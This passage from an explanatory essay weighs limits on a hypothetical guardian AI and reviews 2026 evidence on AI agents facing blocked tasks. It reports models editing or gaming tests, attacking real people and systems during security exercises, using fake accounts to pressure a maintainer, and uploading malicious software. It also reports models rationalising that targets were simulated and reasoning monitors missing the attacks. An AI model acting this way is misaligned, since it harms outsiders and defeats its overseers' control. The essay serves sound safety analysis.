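where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that do equally well in training, before training begins to favour any of them, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody has measured either number for a real system, so the theorem mainly identifies what researchers would have to show.

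As a guardrail, the predictor compares an action with doing nothing. It blocks the action if the action raises the log-odds of a named harm by more than a threshold. (The log-odds of a probability *x* are ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*)).) For a guardian, doing nothing is already very dangerous. Suppose the named harm is that everyone dies, and that a rival would kill everyone:

| Plan | Chance that everyone dies | Change in log-odds from doing nothing |
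|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | −3.6 |
| C | 0.03 | −5.7 |
| D | 0.005 | −7.5 |
| E | 0.9999 | +7.0 |

With a threshold of zero, the guardrail blocks plan E and approves the others, rating the takeover as the safest. If people add "humans lose the power to govern themselves" to the named harms, the takeover is nearly certain to cause a named harm, so the guardrail blocks it too. The list of named harms is much shorter than a list of all human values would be, but an omission could still be very harmful.

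An AI can be honest without addressing what people forgot to ask about, and it can sincerely believe something false. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses the worry that rewarding AIs for saying what they believe could encourage convenient or careless false beliefs. The paper attributes this problem to too simple a definition of honesty, but still finds limits to what training for honesty can achieve. Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which the predictor must be calibrated as well as sincere. Their guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse by people, hostile inputs or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

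According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build the system. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the intended product as an AI that watches, judges and blocks the models people already use. The July 2026 paper sets out what the relabelling process must do but doesn't yet provide a finished algorithm.

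### Proof before action

The Safeguarded AI programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has pursued a stricter check, also called a gatekeeper but very different from Tegmark's. People first write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of which outcomes are acceptable. A powerful AI then proposes a plan, with a proof that the plan meets the specification with at least a given probability. The gatekeeper allows the plan only if the proof is correct.

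Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people would need to trust the model and the specification but not the AI that proposed the plan. That is reasonable for a power grid, where engineers understand the equipment well. But nobody has a mathematical model that predicts what governments and secret laboratories will do for 20 years. The gatekeeper would therefore probably reject a guardian's plan B along with D and E, because nobody could prove much about persuasion. It might accept a small part of plan C, such as a lock that stops certain chips from taking part in large training runs.

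### Failing sooner than breaking a rule

The remaining limits concern what an AI does when people say no. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects the draft with growing concern in the industry about controlling future AI. THE Journal reported that month that the draft puts human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

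Under this code, a rule excludes an action however much the action would help, which settles a question Goertzel left open about the nanny's "strong inhibitions". The ban on workarounds also directly forbids the nearest unblocked strategy, so an AI that follows it can't use permanent sedation to get around a ban on killing. To obey, though, the AI has to recognise workarounds, which means understanding what the rule is for and caring about that more than about the task. The makers still have to align this part of the AI, and they can't do that with a list of rules.

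If a guardian fails at its task, everyone may die. Suppose the ban in plan B is collapsing after ten years and the rules forbid sabotage. The guardian would have to report that it expects to fail, then wait for its operators to authorise plan C or accept the risk. That is a dreadful choice, but people would still decide whether to escalate, as they do under the treaty from Scher and colleagues. If a makers' committee expected to be frightened at that moment, it might want to agree in advance on what it would never authorise.

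Accepting shutdown protects people only if they notice the danger in time. Shutdown could stop a takeover that took months, but not a pathogen that the guardian had already released.

| Limit | Does it remove D and E? | Does it remove B and C? | What people must still get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden list | Only the versions listed | No | Every bad plan similar to a banned one |
| Allowed list | Yes, if no combination of entries amounts to one | Only what the list omits | The wording of each entry |
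| No modelling of minds | Hinders D but not E | Mostly B | The goal itself |
| Narrow tools | E as an AI's choice, but not D by their owners | No | The owners' intentions |
| One-year mandate | Makes E easier to deter | No | A goal that expires too, and some weight on harm |
| Short-term reward | Yes, if no single step is catastrophic | The parts overseers don't understand | The overseers' foresight |
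| Honest guardrail | Yes, if people name both harms | No | The list of harms and the threshold |
| Formal gatekeeper | Yes, if the specification covers both | B, and most of C | The model and the specification |
| Failing sooner than breaking a rule | Yes, if the AI recognises workarounds | C, unless people permit it | The AI's respect for the purpose of the rules |

Makers could combine several of these limits. If three independent checks each miss 5% of disastrous plans, only about one in 8,000 gets past all three. That would protect very well against an AI that stumbled on a disastrous plan. But a guardian that searched a million disastrous plans for one that passed would find about 125. Limits on means, knowledge and time work far better when the AI isn't looking for a way around them, and whether it looks depends on its goal.

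## What do present AI systems do when a narrow task meets an obstacle?

Nobody has a guardian AI to test, so the nearest evidence about whether one would respect its makers' limits is how current AI agents behave when they can't finish a narrow task without breaking a rule. Companies and governments now test agents on tasks nearly as narrow as "prevent rivals", such as retrieving one piece of data, and the agents sometimes meet this obstacle.

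### Tests that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the automatic tests for existing programming problems so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, a function should return 2 under the instructions, but the test accepts only 3. The researchers told the models to put the instructions first and never to edit the tests. A model could pass only by cheating, so the ideal score was zero.

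OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of problems from large software projects when one test was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short problems with one wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. More capable models generally cheated more in the large projects, although newer Claude models from Anthropic cheated less than an older one.

The Claude models cheated mostly by editing the tests, which the researchers had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, often obeyed that ban and found another way to pass without solving the problem. Making the tests read-only therefore worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other methods open, much as an AI banned from one plan moves on to a similar one. Hiding the tests almost eliminated successful cheating but made the models worse at ordinary problems.

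### A stranger's software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. According to Cyber Daily, it had also set the exercise up wrongly, leaving no apparent solution, and hadn't realised it needed to forbid the models from deceiving people.

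UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs with several models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Nine of Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs were among these 10, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

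In its reasoning, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. That suggests the model made a fairly innocent mistake and took a real person for part of the exercise. If so, better information should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During a long task, software periodically replaces a model's history with a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added as many as 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet.

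With all 16 statements in the summary, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the information hadn't lowered the rate at all. Yet after about four statements, it would usually say, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison often did the same, and only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. This wider result depends on what the researchers asked, though. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models gave answers that clearly didn't match their actions.

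Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, but found no clearly bad arguments that the maintainer was real. In 12% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated dates in 2026 as a sign that its surroundings were fake, although it was 2026. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a reliable solution, so the route it had found must be authorised.

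A guardian could use that last argument almost unchanged. It could reason that its makers told it to prevent every rival, so they must have thought this was possible and must therefore have meant to permit whatever it takes.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, but they didn't have access to the training process and say their evidence for this cause is indirect.

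### Information or a ban?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents. It had told Claude models that they had no internet access during security exercises, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a name in a fictional company's system. After trying for a long time without success, it came across a real company with nearly the same name and attacked that company instead. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part.

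Anthropic replayed the moment when Opus 4.7 found the company, with small changes to what the model saw. The table gives the share of runs in which the model crossed the limit, alongside the shares from AISI and *ImpossibleBench*.

| What the researchers added | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the company was real | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 23% |
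| A ban from the operator | Opus 4.7 | 69% | 0% |
| A "do not attack" section, on top of the 16 statements | Mythos 5 | 100% | 12% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions, large projects | Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |

(Most of the Opus 4.7 runs that crossed the limit only read information. In about 21% of the unmodified replays, the model did something more aggressive.)

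Evidence that a target was real made almost no difference to how either Claude model behaved, but telling the models to leave the target alone made a large difference. This is a reason to limit the means a guardian may use rather than rely on informing it about harm. For example, forbidding takeovers might be more effective than explaining that a takeover would be terrible.

However, a ban only helps if someone has written it, and AISI hadn't seen the need for one. Bans also don't always work. Mythos 5 ignored the "do not attack" section in 3 of 25 runs, and with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. If a guardian ignored a ban 12% of the time and met one serious obstacle a year, its chance of obeying the ban every time for 20 years would be about 8%. AISI's ban may have been weaker than Anthropic's because it appeared in a summary of the model's own work, where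 operators wouldn't normally put instructions.

*ImpossibleBench* comes closest to testing how the wording of a goal affects what models do. Its loosest instructions told the model to follow the specification and pass all the tests. A second version omitted the instruction to pass the tests, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time. The models evidently kept pursuing the narrow goal of passing the tests, perhaps because they still received feedback on every test they failed.

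The strictest version of the prompt told the model to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around the tests. This almost eliminated cheating by GPT-5 on short problems, though o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The prompt didn't significantly change how well the models did on ordinary problems. But similar wording helped much less in large projects, and a guardian's job would be larger than any software project.

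These experiments all vary the limits or the evidence around a task. A more direct test of narrow mandates would change only how many things the goal includes. For instance, researchers could give one agent the order "retrieve the data" and another the order "retrieve the data and leave everybody outside the exercise unharmed", then put the same obstacle in front of both.

### A way to give up

Some overstepping may happen because the agent has no good way to stop. Zhong and colleagues gave models the option of ending a task by flagging it for a human. In large projects with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, and reduced their ordinary performance fairly little. The effect on Opus 4.1 was much weaker. Letting models try again after a failure raised cheating from 33% to 38%, averaged over all the models.

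One of Anthropic's four incidents shows what can happen when an AI system has no working way to quit a task. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could no longer complete the exercise. It recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times, and between attempts it broke into someone else's system and read personal information there.

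This was a single run, and a working exit wouldn't excuse the break-in. Still, an AI can more easily follow a rule to fail rather than break a limit if it has a way to fail. An exit is probably most useful when failure does little harm, as when an agent abandons a programming problem. A guardian that gives up, however, may be leaving the world to a rival.

### Smaller obstacles in ordinary work

Models in the security exercises were told to behave like hackers, so the results may be weak evidence about other work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers cases closer to everyday work. Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed restricted data, ran commands on a server by exploiting a flaw in its software, and exceeded limits on its own web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. In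 most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal impact and were much less severe than the earlier incidents. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The October report is a collection of cases, so it doesn't give the share of tasks in which Claude oversteps.

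That share is probably tiny. In monitoring connected with a later model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. But most completions never meet an obstacle, so the figure is reassuring about an AI that summarises documents but much less relevant to a guardian, which mostly deals with people who don't want to stop.

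### Have newer models learned to stop?

Newer models seem to hold back more often, though not in every incident. In the worst of the four incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic replayed the point where the model committed to this plan. Mythos 5 held back on its next step about 23% of the time, its successor Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. These replays cover only one step and start the newer models from Mythos 5's work, so they are weak evidence of what those models would do from the beginning. In a replay of a different incident, Opus 5 almost never held back.

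AISI found a similar fall. Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated security exercises in which earlier attempts had already failed, and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise:

| Model | Share of runs | Main stated reason for holding back in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
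| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

A low rate can have different causes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected practical difficulties, so its score may reflect a lack of ability more than respect for limits. That kind of restraint would disappear as models became more capable. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of room to continue in 153 of its 200 runs.

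The rates depend heavily on the exercise as well. Anthropic simulated the worst of its four incidents in an exercise where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which scored 1% and 0.3% in AISI's exercises, did so about 30% of the time. The two groups didn't measure exactly the same behaviour, but the gap is too wide to treat either figure as a model's general tendency to overstep.

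The most serious doubt is that newer models are better at recognising tests. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs, whereas the later Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the later models are better behaved or just better at recognising when they are being tested.

A rough calculation shows how much of the drop in misbehavior could be due to suspicion of being tested. Suppose Mythos 5.1 misbehaves as often as Mythos 5 when it doesn't suspect a test, and never does when it suspects one. In Anthropic's exercise, it would have to suspect a test in about 63% of runs to bring the rate down from 80% to 30%. In AISI's exercises, it would have to suspect one in 99.5% of runs. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so models can be very suspicious,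 but 99.5% would be remarkable. The lower rates probably reflect both suspicion and real improvement.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse than it otherwise would. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. They might have been more careful with real people. But Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking a real person, so Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such behaviour seriously even when the model says the environment is simulated.

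### Bounded goals that don't stay bounded

In all of these cases, an obstacle blocked the agent from its goal. Other experiments test whether language models can pursue a modest goal without going further than it requires when there is no obstacle.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) placed language models in simple simulations that last for many steps. In some, the model had homeostatic goals, meaning one or more quantities to keep near a set level. In others, it had to balance several goals that have no upper limit. Both tasks call for a dull, even-handed strategy, but the models could drift into maximising a single quantity and neglecting the rest. Pihlakas and Kuriakose use this result to challenge the common assumption that language models are safer than older kinds of AI agent because they only predict the next piece of text.

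This matters for any guardian whose safety depends on balancing its main task against something else. Even if its makers write a formula that weights the two well, the AI might gradually stop following it. However, the simulations are very simple, and a language model predicts its next move from text that includes its earlier moves. Some of the drift could therefore come from the model repeating its own pattern, without any underlying desire for more of something, though the distinction would probably matter little to people the guardian harmed.

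*SimulCost* (2026) describes a milder version of the enchanted broomstick's problem. It tests how well language models choose settings for physics simulations when every attempt uses computing time. Experts who read the models' reasoning found cases where a model had an acceptable answer but kept looking for the "optimal solution", despite explicit instructions that every attempt added to the total computing time. Other models used far more precision than the task needed. Some made the opposite mistake and stopped too early, at an answer that only looked settled.

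### How far does this carry over to a guardian?

The 2026 incidents are small but real examples of an AI acting harmfully, without hostility, because its task did not account for the people it could affect. The models had to find a piece of data, and nobody had told them to hurt anyone. Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing any goal beyond the exercises, and described the problem as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task".

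Present models obey some limits even when these get in the way of the task, so the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that an AI with a narrow task will ignore every limit. A few extra sentences took GPT-5 from cheating nearly always to hardly ever, and an operator's ban stopped Opus 4.7 completely. A guardian that only maximised its chance of success would treat such a ban as one more obstacle, unless the ban were part of its goal. Training seems to have given present models some respect for instructions as well as a strong push to finish the task. Which one prevails depends on the wording, the length of the task and whether there is another way out.

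We can't estimate from these results how likely a superintelligent guardian would be to kill everyone or take over the world. The alarming rates come from exercises that were unusually hard or impossible, with safeguards switched off, and nobody knows whether a guardian's makers would train it in a similar way. Greater ability could also make these outcomes more or less likely. A guardian would understand its instructions better than Mythos 5 did, but it would also meet fewer of the practical difficulties that made Mythos 5 give up.

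The guardian's makers also can't settle the matter by testing it first. They could only test it in a simulated world with rivals, and a superintelligence would presumably notice the simulation. Monitoring its reasoning may not be enough either. When Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the four incidents, it found that the ones that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed Mythos 5, because they also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.
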